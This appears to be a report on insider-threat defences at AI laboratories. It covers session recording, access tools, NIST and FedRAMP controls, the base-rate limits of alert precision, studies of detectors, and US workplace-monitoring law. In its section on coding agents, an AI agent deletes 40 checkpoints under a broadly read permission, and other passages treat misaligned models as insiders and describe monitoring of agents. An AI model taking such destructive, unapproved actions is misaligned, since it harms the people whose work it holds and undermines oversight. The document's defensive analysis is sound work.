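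Emergency access can keep most of the other safeguards. The engineer still signs in as herself, the gateway records her session, and her permission expires. The system can alert the security team as soon as she uses emergency access, and someone can review each use the next day. Emergency access needn't include permission to send weights outside the cluster, because restarting a run doesn't require that. If staff use it every week, the normal approval process is probably too slow.

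### Three ways to record a session

The oldest of these methods records the terminal, the text window where an engineer types commands and reads the output. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF*, documentation for a commercial access gateway, says the gateway's default recording captures only what the terminal displays. The recording usually omits passwords because the terminal doesn't display them as people type. If an engineer runs a script, the recording shows the script's output but not the commands inside it.

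Recording every keystroke would capture more, including passwords. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL*, a guide for users of its Linux operating system, warns that this option, which is off by default, stores all typed passwords in plain text. SIMP's *Session Audit*, documentation for a set of Linux security tools, points out that even a recorder that ignores typing that isn't shown on the screen can capture secrets, because some programs print passwords there. A failed training job that prints all its settings could also put secrets in the recording.

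The second method records activity at the operating system's kernel, the core software that other programs use to open files, start programs or connect to the network. It can log the commands that a script runs. Jones (2020), introducing this feature for Teleport, described it as turning an unstructured session into a stream of structured events. Software can search these events and apply triggers to them more reliably than it can interpret a page of text. However, a kernel record can show that a program opened a checkpoint but not what it did with the contents.

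Screen video is most useful for graphical work because it shows charts, web pages and remote desktops as the engineer saw them. However, software has to recognize the text in each image before anyone can search it. Some gateways avoid video where possible. HashiCorp's *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording* describes a product that stores a terminal session's exact data stream instead of capturing the screen.

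| Method | What it shows | What it cannot show | Storage in the example below | Risk of capturing passwords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal text | Commands and replies as they appeared | Commands inside scripts; work outside the terminal | 0.1 terabytes a year | Low if it skips hidden typing, high if it stores every key |
| Kernel events | Programs started, files opened, network connections | What the engineer saw; what a program did with a file's contents | 1.8 terabytes a year, possibly far more | Passwords typed as part of a command |
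| Screen video | Everything visible, including charts and web pages | Programs running out of sight | 22.5 terabytes a year | Any password or key on display, along with private messages |

The storage figures assume 200 engineers who each spend two hours a day in recorded sessions, 250 days a year, or 100,000 hours in total. Terminal text takes up one megabyte an hour. Kernel recording logs ten events a second at 500 bytes each, or 18 megabytes an hour. Video runs at 500 kilobits a second, or 225 megabytes an hour. These rates are guesses, and real sessions would vary a lot.

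The kernel estimate is the least certain, because a program that reads training data may open a thousand files a second. At that rate, a year of kernel events would fill 180 terabytes, eight times as much as the video. An organization would have to filter these events, for example by logging every access to a checkpoint but only a summary of access to ordinary training data.

Storage is unlikely to stop a laboratory from recording sessions on video. A year of video in this example would need about as much space as 11 copies of a two-terabyte model. Reviewing the video is much more expensive, because watching all of it would take 50 full-time reviewers, each watching 2,000 hours a year. In practice, a laboratory would have to review a sample, plus any session that set off a trigger or involved emergency access.

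Recordings also need protection because they may contain passwords and private messages. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026), part of the rules for cloud companies that serve US agencies, includes just-in-time access to logs as an optional measure.

### Why research is harder to record than administration

An administrator's work is fairly predictable. If an engineer's task is to restart a run, a reviewer can guess most of the commands she'll need and notice any others. Researchers write new code every day, so a reviewer often has no expected set of commands to compare theirs with. OpenAI described its research workloads as diverse and rapidly evolving, and said this makes them unusually difficult to secure.

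Many researchers work in notebooks, which are web pages where they write short pieces of code that a program on the cluster runs. A terminal recorder may capture only the command that started the notebook. Kernel events would show one long-running program opening files, but not which piece of code opened them. The saved notebook isn't a reliable record of what ran, because a researcher can edit or delete code after running it. It would be better for the notebook server to log each piece of code as it runs, along with who ran it.

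Remote code editors can cause false alarms about bulk file access. The editor's window is on the researcher's laptop, while a helper program on the cluster opens and searches files. When she opens a project, the helper may read thousands of files to build an index. This can set off a trigger meant to catch someone collecting documents, even though she may have looked at only two files. If the company turns the trigger off for editors, it loses a way to detect real bulk copying.

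In an interactive job, a researcher requests machines from the cluster's scheduling software and then works on them directly. The gateway may record her terminal, but kernel events come from the machines the scheduler chose, possibly hundreds of them. To link these records, investigators need a job number that appears in all of them.

Most training happens when nobody is logged in. A researcher can submit a job on Friday and log out. If the job copies a checkpoint on Sunday, the session recording contains the submission but not the copying. Her permission may also have expired by then, while the job continues under its own credential. A useful record would connect the job to the person who submitted it, the exact version of the code it ran, and the files it read and wrote.

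NIST acknowledges that recording sessions can also affect a system's performance. In a large training run, many machines work in step, so a recorder that delays one of them may delay the rest. A laboratory might therefore limit detailed recording to the machines people log in to, and use lighter event logs on the machines that do the training.

### What the recordings miss

Some gaps remain whichever method a laboratory chooses.

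- People with full control of a machine may also control the recorder on it. Red Hat's *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* states that Linux's most powerful account, root, can disable or bypass the recording. Recording at the gateway and storing logs on a separate system make the records less dependent on that person's honesty.
- Some access never passes through the gateway. The cloud provider's staff and the people who maintain the hardware may have their own ways in, with logs that the laboratory doesn't hold.
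- Recorders break. The laboratory then has to choose between ending the session, which could interrupt an urgent repair, and letting it continue without a recording. Either way, someone should get an alert.

Limits on outgoing data work even when session recordings are incomplete. OpenAI's research environment blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, though as of May 2025 it called this limit preliminary. It expects eventually to lower the limit enough that stealing a model without detection becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken into many of its other systems. At a hypothetical limit of ten megabits a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 18.5 days to transfer. A speed limit does not protect short documents, because they transfer quickly even at low speeds.

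### Tools that replace logins

The engineer may not need to log in to the machines. The laboratory could give her a tool that can only restart a run from its latest checkpoint, excluding one machine. She enters the run number and the machine number, and the tool restarts the run under its own account. She never gets a command line or permission to read the checkpoint.

This reduces risk because she can do much less, whether by mistake or on purpose. The company also doesn't need to record her screen or keystrokes, because one line with her name, the two numbers, the time and the result can describe everything she did. If tools handled 80% of the sessions in the storage example, the recorded hours would fall from 100,000 to 20,000, and watching them all would take ten reviewers instead of 50.

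OpenAI and Anthropic already apply a version of this to infrastructure changes. At OpenAI, engineers write the intended configuration as code, and automated systems deploy it after more than one person approves it. OpenAI also restricts who can start these systems because they hold secrets. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, along with digital signatures that tie each change to its author. In both cases, the reviewed code makes up much of the record.

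Somebody has to build each tool in advance, though, so an unfamiliar failure may still require a login. The tool's account also needs powerful permissions, which gives its maintainers some of the broadest access in the company. The benefit mostly disappears if the tool accepts any script the engineer wants to run, because that gives the engineer much the same access as a login.

### How the design fits NIST's controls

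Government buyers often use SP 800-53 as a checklist. FedRAMP, the US program that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, sorts the controls into three baselines, from Class B with the fewest to Class D with the most. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* and *Audit and Accountability (AU)* list the baselines that include each control.

| Part of the design | NIST control | What it requires | FedRAMP baselines |
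| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privileged actions | AC-6(9) | Log each use of a privileged function | C and D |
| Two-person approval | AC-3(2) | Have two authorized people approve chosen commands or actions | None |
| Emergency access | AC-3(10) | Allow an audited override in defined conditions | None |
| Expiry | AC-2(2) | Automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts | C and D |
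| Gateway | AC-17(3) | Route remote access through managed control points | C and D |
| Session recording | AU-14 | Be able to record or view a session's content in defined circumstances | None |
| Review of commands | AU-6(8) | Analyse the full text of privileged commands on a separate system | None |
| Control of the logs | AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | C and D |
| Attribution | AU-10 | Provide irrefutable evidence of who, or what process acting for them, took an action | D only |

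A log of privileged functions would show that the engineer restarted the run. A session audit would also record the content of her session, including what she looked at before deciding. NIST treats session audits as more intrusive. It tells organizations to consult lawyers and privacy officials, and to turn on session auditing in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular person.

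A recording that starts only after someone comes under suspicion can't show what they did before. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads because it already had 19 months of logs. Instead of waiting for suspicion, a laboratory could start recording at any login with direct access to weights. That would record more people than NIST's example does, but only while they use access that most of their colleagues don't have.

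No FedRAMP baseline includes session audit or two-person approval, so a cloud company could meet all the controls in Class D without recording sessions. Anthropic's statement that its program incorporates standards from SP 800-53 therefore doesn't show whether it records sessions. *Insider Threat Overlays*, a 2018 selection of controls for national security systems from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, does include session audit. It addresses insiders specifically, so laboratories may find it a closer guide than FedRAMP.

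### When a coding agent uses the engineer's account

Suppose the engineer asks an AI coding agent to find out why the run stopped. The agent works under her account and runs 400 commands in 20 minutes. It concludes that the disk is full and deletes 40 old checkpoints. A log that names only the account would attribute the deletions to her.

That entry correctly identifies the account but is misleading about the engineer, because it doesn't show whether she ordered the deletion, approved it when the agent asked, or had no part in it. An investigator might accuse her of sabotage because of it. If she had wanted to destroy the checkpoints, she could use the same entry to blame the agent. It also wouldn't help the security team decide whether to suspend the engineer, the agent or both.

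A better log would give the agent its own identity and connect each action to a person.

| What to record | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Person | The on-call engineer, signed in with her physical key |
| Agent | The agent's own identity and the version of its model |
| Instruction | Find out why the run stopped |
| Action and result | Deleted 40 checkpoints |
| Authority | General permission to remove temporary files; nobody approved this deletion |

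The last row matters most, because "authorized" can mean several things. The engineer might have told the agent to delete those files, approved a command it proposed, or given it broad permission an hour earlier. With this record, an investigator could see that the agent had interpreted a general permission too broadly, and that the engineer's mistake, if she made one, was granting it. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent or submits a job, the records of that work should also include her name and the original instruction.

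The laboratory could let the agent read error logs freely and require her approval only before it deletes something, changes permissions or moves data. If she had to approve all 400 commands, she would soon stop reading them. The agent's credential should also be narrower than hers. If it had allowed the agent to read the error logs but not delete checkpoints, the agent would have had to stop and ask.

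Official rules don't cover this well. AU-10 requires evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" did something, so an organization could perhaps comply without recording whether it was the person or the process. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) calls for secure authentication of non-user accounts and services, and FedRAMP linked this rule to AU-10 in October 2026. Authentication can identify the agent but doesn't establish who told it to act.

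Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that agencies should treat AI models with authorized access as potential insiders. They point out that most existing insider-threat rules refer to a person or personnel, and they recommend continuously monitoring what the models do. Their claim that a model's risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from an employee's is too strong, since much of their evidence comes from controlled tests and the threat of prosecution doesn't deter a model as it might a person. The comparison is still useful for logging, because an organization that gives each employee a separate account has the same reason to give each agent one.

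OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of agents. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face incident that July, describes automated systems that examine agents' tool use, available reasoning and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of these systems detecting concerning activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. The company was also reducing standing privileges and improving its ability to collect security logs, which suggests that its logs had gaps at the time.

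The August post doesn't explain how OpenAI connects an agent's action to the person who authorized it. Two-person approval depends on that connection. If one agent can submit a request under the engineer's account and another can approve it under her colleague's, the request may get approved without any human reading it. Requiring the approver to touch a physical key would at least ensure that a person is present.

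## How often is an alert about an insider right?

Most alerts about insiders are probably false alarms, even from a good detector, because so few employees steal. If one employee in a thousand is a thief, and a detector catches 80% of thieves but flags only 1% of innocent staff in a year, about 7% of the people it flags will be thieves. Published tests often show better results, mainly because they simulate companies with far more thieves and much more predictable staff than real ones.

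### Why a good detector is usually wrong

The detection rate is the share of thieves that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. An analyst who receives an alert needs a different number, the share of alerts that are correct, which researchers call precision. This also depends on the base rate, the share of monitored people who are actually stealing:

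share correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

A hypothetical company has 5,000 staff, five of whom steal in a given year. Its detector flags four of the five. It also flags 1% of the 4,995 innocent people, or about 50, so four of the roughly 54 people flagged are thieves.

If the detector instead flags 1% of innocent staff every week, it produces about 2,600 false alerts a year. If each week's flags fall at random, about 2,000 innocent people will get at least one alert. A vendor's claim of a "1% false-positive rate" is therefore close to meaningless without a time period.

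Because theft clusters around departures, the company could check only the 500 people who are leaving, who include three of the five thieves. On average, the detector would flag 2.4 of those three thieves and about five innocent people, so roughly one flag in three would be right.

| People checked | False-positive rate | Thieves flagged | False alerts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
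| All 5,000 staff | 1% a year | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| All 5,000 staff | 1% a week | 4 | 2,600 | 0.15% |
| 500 leavers | 1%, checked once | 2.4 | 5 | 33% |
| 500 leavers | 5%, checked once | 2.4 | 25 | 9% |

The improvement comes entirely from the base rate, which is 0.6% among leavers and 0.1% among all staff. The calculation assumes that the detector works equally well on leavers, which is doubtful. People who are leaving hand over projects, clear out folders and copy personal photos, so more innocent people will look odd. If the detector flags 5% of innocent leavers, only about one flag in 11 is right.

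Checking only leavers also misses the two thieves who stay, one of whom might be selling documents to a foreign government year after year. It can also miss a leaver who finished copying before the period under review. The company would find about half of its thieves instead of 80%.

The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) used almost the same figures for lie detectors: 10,000 federal employees, ten spies, and a test that would catch 80% of the spies. In a press release, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the Academies advised the government not to rely on polygraphs to screen staff. Stefan Axelsson had applied the same reasoning to computer intrusions in 2000. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher complained that it was still unclear how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. In the invented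 company, at least half of the flagged people would be thieves only if the detector flagged no more than four innocent people a year, or 0.08% of innocent staff.

Alerts that are mostly wrong can still be useful if a quick, private check clears most of the innocent people. Suppose an analyst's check clears 90% of the 50 innocent people and keeps 90% of the four thieves. That leaves five innocent people and 3.6 thieves, so about 42% of the remaining alerts are right. However, the check won't clear an innocent person if its evidence looks unusual for the same reason that triggered the alert. If someone has just changed projects, her file records and chat messages will both look unusual, so reading the messages won't clear her, but asking her manager might.

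### How detectors choose whom to flag

Fixed rules, such as flagging anyone who copies more than 50 files after 8 p.m., are the simplest method, and analysts can easily see why one raised an alert. *Facade*, a Google paper (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), says that rules work very well on the specific behaviour they target but are nearly impossible to keep up to date for everything an attacker might try.

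A detector can instead compare each day with the same person's past. If it flags the most unusual 1% of each person's working days, it flags everyone two or three times a year. A company of 5,000 would get about 12,500 alerts a year whether or not anyone was stealing. The detector would also miss a thief who had copied a little every week from the start.

Peer comparison means checking whether colleagues in similar jobs do the same thing. Google has used an elaborate version, called Facade, since 2018. When an engineer opens a document, Facade compares the people who opened it before with the people the engineer works with, as inferred from meetings, code reviews and managers. It scores the access without reading the document, and the score is high if the two groups have little in common.

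Google has too few known thefts to train such a system on them. Facade therefore learns to tell real access records from fake ones, which pair an employee with a file that someone else opened. As a result, the score doesn't rise just because a file is rarely opened, as long as the engineer who opens it is the sort of person who would.

Language models can read activity records as text. In one approach, researchers train a model on the days of innocent workers, then score each day by how badly the model predicts what the worker did. In another, they give a general-purpose model the logs and ask it whom to investigate.

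### Why research work confuses a baseline

Suppose a researcher works until 3 a.m. for two weeks before a deadline, copies a two-terabyte checkpoint to another cluster, then joins a new project and opens 300 documents that are new to her. All of this is ordinary research, but a detector that compared her activity only with her own past would flag every part of it. A longer history that included earlier deadlines would help with the late nights, but not with the new project, because it would cover only her old work.

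If she routinely moves two terabytes and the threshold is raised until that stops causing alerts, the detector also won't flag her for copying a set of model weights of the same size.

Peer comparison works better when a whole team's behavior changes. Facade ignores an odd-looking event if several people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time. For web requests and other calls to internal systems, this filter cut false positives by more than a factor of 20 at the strictest settings. But a research project may have only four people, each doing something different, which leaves no real peer group. A file's destination is probably a better clue than its size or the time of day, as it would have been with Ding's uploads.

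### PRODIGAL, a test on a real company's records

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded one of the few public tests of insider-threat detection on real employees. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the first results of the project, called PRODIGAL. Commercial monitoring software recorded roughly 1,000 actions per day for each of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company. A separate team led by CERT wrote theft and sabotage scenarios based on known cases and added them to the records of some of these employees. The researchers learned which employees had been chosen only after running their detectors. The fake insiders were about 0.2% of the staff, so the base rate was fairly realistic.

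The researchers scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious day above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best scores reached 0.98, but AUC is a poor guide to the alerts an analyst would see. The data for September 2012 included 98 malicious days. A detector with an AUC of 0.970 had two of them among its 50 top-ranked days, while another with an AUC of 0.806 had nine.

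Even the better of these two lists was wrong 41 times out of 50. An analyst who went through that detector's top 5,000 days would have found 48 malicious ones, or about 1%. These figures assume that all the real employees were innocent, which nobody checked. For this reason, Goldberg, Young and colleagues could not measure the true precision or false-alarm rate, as they acknowledge in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), the project's final paper.

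The final paper covers 16 months and 54 added incidents. A combination of detectors averaged an AUC of 0.85, against 0.89 for the best single detector each month. The combination's score is the more useful figure, because the best detector changed from month to month and nobody could have picked it in advance. In October 2012, two groups of three fake insiders were stealing material to start a rival company. The best detector ranked a day of one group's activity 13th and a day of the other's 17th, out of about 150,000, so an analyst could have found both groups in an afternoon.

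Detectors built for a specific crime generally did worse than the combination. The one for intellectual-property theft had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on two of three thefts that used screenshots. Ding also copied screenshots.

### Google's test with volunteer attackers

The test in the Facade paper is closer to an AI laboratory's situation. Under supervision, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own area of work. Some looked for unpublished AI research, source code and model weights. Kantchelian and colleagues then checked how highly Facade ranked these fifteen among more than 100,000 employees.

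Reviewing individual events took too much work. To find attackers in three of the four target areas, analysts would have had to read one event in 10,000, which meant thousands a day. Ranking people by their past week of activity worked better. With ten reviews a day, analysts would have found three or four of the 15 attackers, assuming they recognized every attacker they reviewed.

The paper describes this as a false-positive rate below 0.01%, which is correct for a single day. Ten reviews a day for two weeks comes to 140 people, so about one review in 40 would have found an attacker. Google presumably has fewer than 15 attackers in a normal two-week period. With only one attacker and the same detection rate, analysts would probably have reviewed 140 innocent people and missed the attacker.

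The volunteers also looked at things unrelated to their jobs, which is the behaviour Facade detects best. Kantchelian and colleagues write that Facade cannot detect someone who takes files relevant to their own work, and that Google relies on other defences for this. Facade had been running for about four years when Ding began uploading documents about chips he worked with. The paper doesn't mention Ding, but his case fits this limitation well.

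Facade has two further gaps for AI laboratories. It has no good way to represent AI agents, which don't have meetings or managers, and the paper leaves open how to handle one-off commands that people type on a machine. Google has published Facade's code, so a laboratory could train a version on its own document logs, but it would need another monitoring tool for its training clusters.

### CERT's simulated companies

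Few employers share their staff's activity logs, so most academic studies use synthetic data from CERT. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), a paper that uses two of these datasets, release 4.2 simulates 1,000 employees and about 33 million actions from January 2010 to June 2011. Experts added 7,316 malicious actions by 70 of the employees. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious.

In release 4.2, 7% of the staff are malicious, 70 times the share in the invented company. If a detector caught 80% of the malicious staff and flagged 1% of the innocent, about 86% of the people it flagged in release 4.2 would be malicious, compared with 7% in the invented company. The base rate is much lower in studies that count days or single actions instead of people, so readers need to know what each study counted before they compare results.

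CERT also generated the simulated employees' innocent behaviour by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real staff are far more varied, so studies using the data may understate false alarms. Even so, these studies often report false-positive rates of around 1%, which would be too high to be usable at Google. At 10 million events a day, even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alerts.

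A near-perfect score on CERT's simulated data may reflect the simulation more than the detector. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites a 2025 study called Chimera, in which existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT data but 0.83 on a newer simulation with more varied attacks. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, with a maximum of 1. The newer data are also synthetic, so 0.83 isn't an estimate of how well these detectors would work in a real office.

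### Recent tests of language models

Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, used one language model to turn each stretch of ten log entries into a list of warning signs and another to judge the lists. Their best version scored 11.4 percentage points higher on F1 than an earlier system, which had caught every attack but with low precision. However, 46% of the stretches they tested were malicious, and all the stretches came from the 99 malicious employees, so the test included no innocent employees. Alghamdi et al. acknowledge that their precision figures don't reflect the real base rate.

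Flynt gave ten language models 51 days of records from a simulated company and scored them on finding two insiders. All ten found both. Eight of them had the same F1 score of 0.80, but in an earlier period when nobody was misbehaving, the best of them flagged one of 48 people and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39. With only two insiders to find, one false alert lowers F1 from 1 to 0.80, so the ranking of the models shouldn't carry much weight.

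One of the insiders tricked a colleague, Chris, over the phone and then logged in to his account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still wrongly classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. An analyst who trusted those eight would have opened a case against the victim. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him because the login came from an unfamiliar device while he was working normally on his own device.

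Language models can also flag people for their position or personality rather than their activity. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) trained a model on the days of innocent workers in CERT's release 4.2. The text for each day included the worker's activity, place in the organization and simulated personality scores. When the model's score for a day counted all of this text, it ranked an insider's malicious days above the same person's normal days 68% of the time. When the score counted only the activity, it did so 85% of the time.

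The profile was left out of the score but still influenced it, because the model read the profile. When Angdembay paired a day's activity with another worker's profile, the score went up. A researcher with an unusual role could therefore get a higher score than a colleague who did the same things.

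## What may employers record in the United States and elsewhere outside Europe?

In most of the United States, an employer that tells its staff about monitoring may record nearly everything they do on its computers. The strictest limits apply to recording in-person conversations, accessing employees' private accounts, monitoring staff who organize with one another, and scrutinizing people more closely because of where they come from. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has additional rules, including three laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. In several places in Canada and Asia, employers must give more justification for monitoring than US federal law requires.

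### Messages in transit and messages in storage

The federal Wiretap Act (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023) makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to intercept phone calls, electronic messages or private speech. Organizations risk fines of up to $500,000 and civil suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

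Employers rely mainly on the Act's consent exception. Interception is legal if one party to the communication agreed to it beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An engineer who signs a monitoring policy has probably consented to the interception of every message she sends or receives at work. Under federal law, the people she writes to don't have to agree or know. Government agencies use warning banners largely to obtain the same kind of consent.

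A second exception lets a communication provider's staff intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". A laboratory that runs its own mail server could use this exception to look for source code leaving the company, but it would have more trouble defending routine reading of everyone's mail. If the laboratory rents its chat service from another company, it may not count as the provider, so consent is the safer basis.

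The Act also lets a provider protect itself or its users from fraud and abuse by logging that somebody sent a message. Such logs carry less legal risk than recordings of what people wrote.

The Stored Communications Act, in the U.S. Code chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bans unauthorized access to systems that hold stored messages. The ban doesn't apply if the service's provider authorizes the access, or if a user authorizes access to their own messages. A company that runs its own email server can therefore generally read old email on it. An outside company that stores the messages may release them with the consent of the sender or a recipient. For some storage services, the consent of the subscriber, usually the employer, is enough.

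Trade-secret law gives companies a reason to monitor, because it requires them to take reasonable steps to protect their secrets. An attorney writing for National Law Review lists IT monitoring among those steps, along with access controls and confidentiality agreements. A laboratory that kept no records might find it harder to win a case like the one against Ding.

### Keystrokes, chat, private accounts and room audio

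The Wiretap Act doesn't clearly cover keystroke recording. An engineer who types code into a file on her laptop isn't communicating with anyone, so there may be nothing to intercept. Typing into a chat window is closer to what the Act protects. If she has signed a policy that mentions keystrokes and screen images, the distinction matters much less, because she has consented either way.

Work chat is the easiest case because the company controls the accounts, employees consent through its policy, and investigators usually read stored copies. This includes direct messages. But in California, section 631 of the Penal Code requires the consent of all parties before anyone reads messages in transit. Scanning email as it leaves may therefore raise questions about outside recipients' consent that searching the mail server afterwards would not.

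Employers need to take more care with private accounts. If the engineer opens her personal webmail on her work laptop, screen capture records the message she is reading, and a policy that covers all use of the device probably allows that. But the keystroke log may also contain her password. If an analyst used it to log in to her account, neither she nor the webmail company would have authorized the access. A first offence under the Stored Communications Act carries up to one year in prison, or five if the purpose was commercial advantage.

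Courts have disagreed about how much of a webmail account the Act protects. The *Cert Petition*, one party's request for the US Supreme Court to hear a South Carolina case, describes the split. South Carolina's highest court held that webmail is in protected "electronic storage" only until the recipient has read it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes California, had held that it makes no difference whether a message has already been accessed. A laboratory in San Francisco should therefore assume that opened messages are protected too. It can still use its own records of what went into a private account, as Google did with Ding, and leave any search of the account to the police or a court.

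Room audio has the strictest rules. The provider exception covers calls and electronic messages but not in-person speech, so a company cannot justify bugging its own conference room as a way to protect its property. The Wiretap Act specifically covers devices that pick up speech on the premises of businesses engaged in interstate commerce. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, and an employer that hid a recorder to catch a leaker could face the same charge if nobody in the conversation had consented.

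Unlike federal law, section 632 of California's Penal Code requires every party to consent before anyone records a confidential conversation. A manager who secretly records a meeting with an engineer may comply with federal law, because the manager is one of the parties, but still violate California's. AI tools that record meetings to produce notes raise the same problem, while cameras without microphones avoid it.

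### Which states require notice

New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine all require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. The law firm Fisher Phillips' guide *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* describes the New York, Connecticut and Delaware laws as primarily about notice. An employer in those three states that gives the required notice can therefore monitor about as much as it could before.

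Connecticut's new electronic monitoring law took effect on October 1, 2026, replacing one from 1998 (Workplace Privacy Report, *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law*, 2026). Notices must now name the places where monitoring may happen, and employers must post them there (Connecticut General Assembly, official summary of *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees*, 2026). New hires also get a plain-language statement of the prohibited activities that the employer may monitor without prior written notice.

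This design suits cameras better than software, because if every laptop records its user, every desk is a monitored location. Wiggin and Dana's *New Connecticut Law Targets Employee Monitoring and Surveillance Practices* (2026) quotes a definition of electronic monitoring that covers only information collected on the employer's premises, so the act may not cover an engineer who works from home, even though the same program records her there.

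According to Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York*, Maine's law bars employers from conducting surveillance in an employee's home, on her personal property or in her own car unless the job requires it, and lets her refuse to install monitoring apps on her own phone. It is unclear whether a company laptop that records its own screen while she works at home counts as surveillance in the home. Switching on the laptop's webcam would be much harder to defend. The law took effect in July 2026. Fisher Phillips expected the date to be July 14, while Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance* gave July 29.

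| Jurisdiction | Notice | Legal basis | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal law | No general duty, but notice helps to establish consent | Wiretap Act; Stored Communications Act | No secret recording of speech without one party's consent; no unauthorized access to stored messages |
| New York | Written, at hire, with the employee's acknowledgement | Civil Rights Law § 52-c | Mainly the duty to give notice |
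| Connecticut | Written, and posted where monitoring may happen | General Statutes § 31-48d, as replaced in 2026 | Mainly the duty to give notice |
| Delaware | Daily electronic notice, or a single notice that the employee acknowledges | Delaware Code, title 19, § 705 | Mainly the duty to give notice |
| Maine | Written, every year; applicants hear at interview | Public Law 2025, chapter 524 | Surveillance in homes and personal cars; apps on personal devices |
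| California | Notice of what personal data the company collects and why | Consumer Privacy Act; SB 947 and AB 1883 (2026) | Firing on a score alone; AI that infers emotions |

The fines are small. Maine's range from $100 to $500 per violation, and employees there cannot sue under the law. A committee version of Connecticut's bill set maximums of $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). For a large laboratory, the greater risk is that failing to give notice weakens its claim that staff consented to monitoring. Without consent, some of that monitoring could violate the Wiretap Act.

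### What California adds

California has no general law requiring advance notice of each monitoring tool. GovBuddy's *AB 1221* (2026) records that a bill requiring 30 days' written notice failed. However, the California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger companies since 2023. They are entitled to know what personal data their employer collects and why, and can ask to see, correct and sometimes delete it. The company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Recording the screens of people with access to model weights should pass that test more easily than recording those of the whole marketing department.

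SB 947, which applies from July 1, 2027, will probably affect insider-threat programs more than any other law. Under its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an "automated decision system" to discipline or fire someone. The term covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output assists or replaces human decision-making and materially affects people. The definition excludes firewalls and tools for managing identity and access, and so most PAM software, but it doesn't exclude software that ranks employees by how suspicious they look. It is unclear whether a fixed rule about copying 50 files would count as data analytics.

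Suppose a laboratory wants to fire an engineer mainly because such a detector put her at the top of its list. A person must first corroborate the result. If the reviewer can't, or concludes that the result is wrong or misleading, the laboratory may not use it. If the laboratory does fire her, it must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human reviewed the decision. She can then ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. This doesn't appear to require the laboratory to reveal the trigger's threshold, which security teams prefer to keep secret.

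The human review may be weak, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the score. The law lets reviewers use other evidence, such as witness interviews and evaluations by the employee's manager, but doesn't require it. It is also unclear whether suspending the employee's access during an investigation counts as discipline. A company that suspended accounts for a day while it investigated would have a good argument that it does not.

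AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that recognize or predict an employee's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) defines surveillance tools broadly enough to include software that reads messages. Scoring engineers' chats for anger to predict theft would therefore probably be illegal, while an ordinary search of the same chats for a codename would not. The act also allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", and employers may argue about how much that covers.

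The third law, AB 1331, bars surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Earlier drafts also protected other staff areas and off-duty hours, but the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) does not. Neither AB 1331 nor AB 1883 sets a start date, so both should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws passed in 2026.

All three laws cap penalties at $500 per violation. National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026) notes that employees may also be able to claim penalties for AB 1883 violations on the state's behalf under a separate act, which could multiply the cost if a tool covers thousands of people. Each law exempts some national-security work, but only operations covered by a federal law, regulation or binding contract. A laboratory with one Pentagon contract could not use it to exempt staff who don't work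 on that contract.

### Staff who organize

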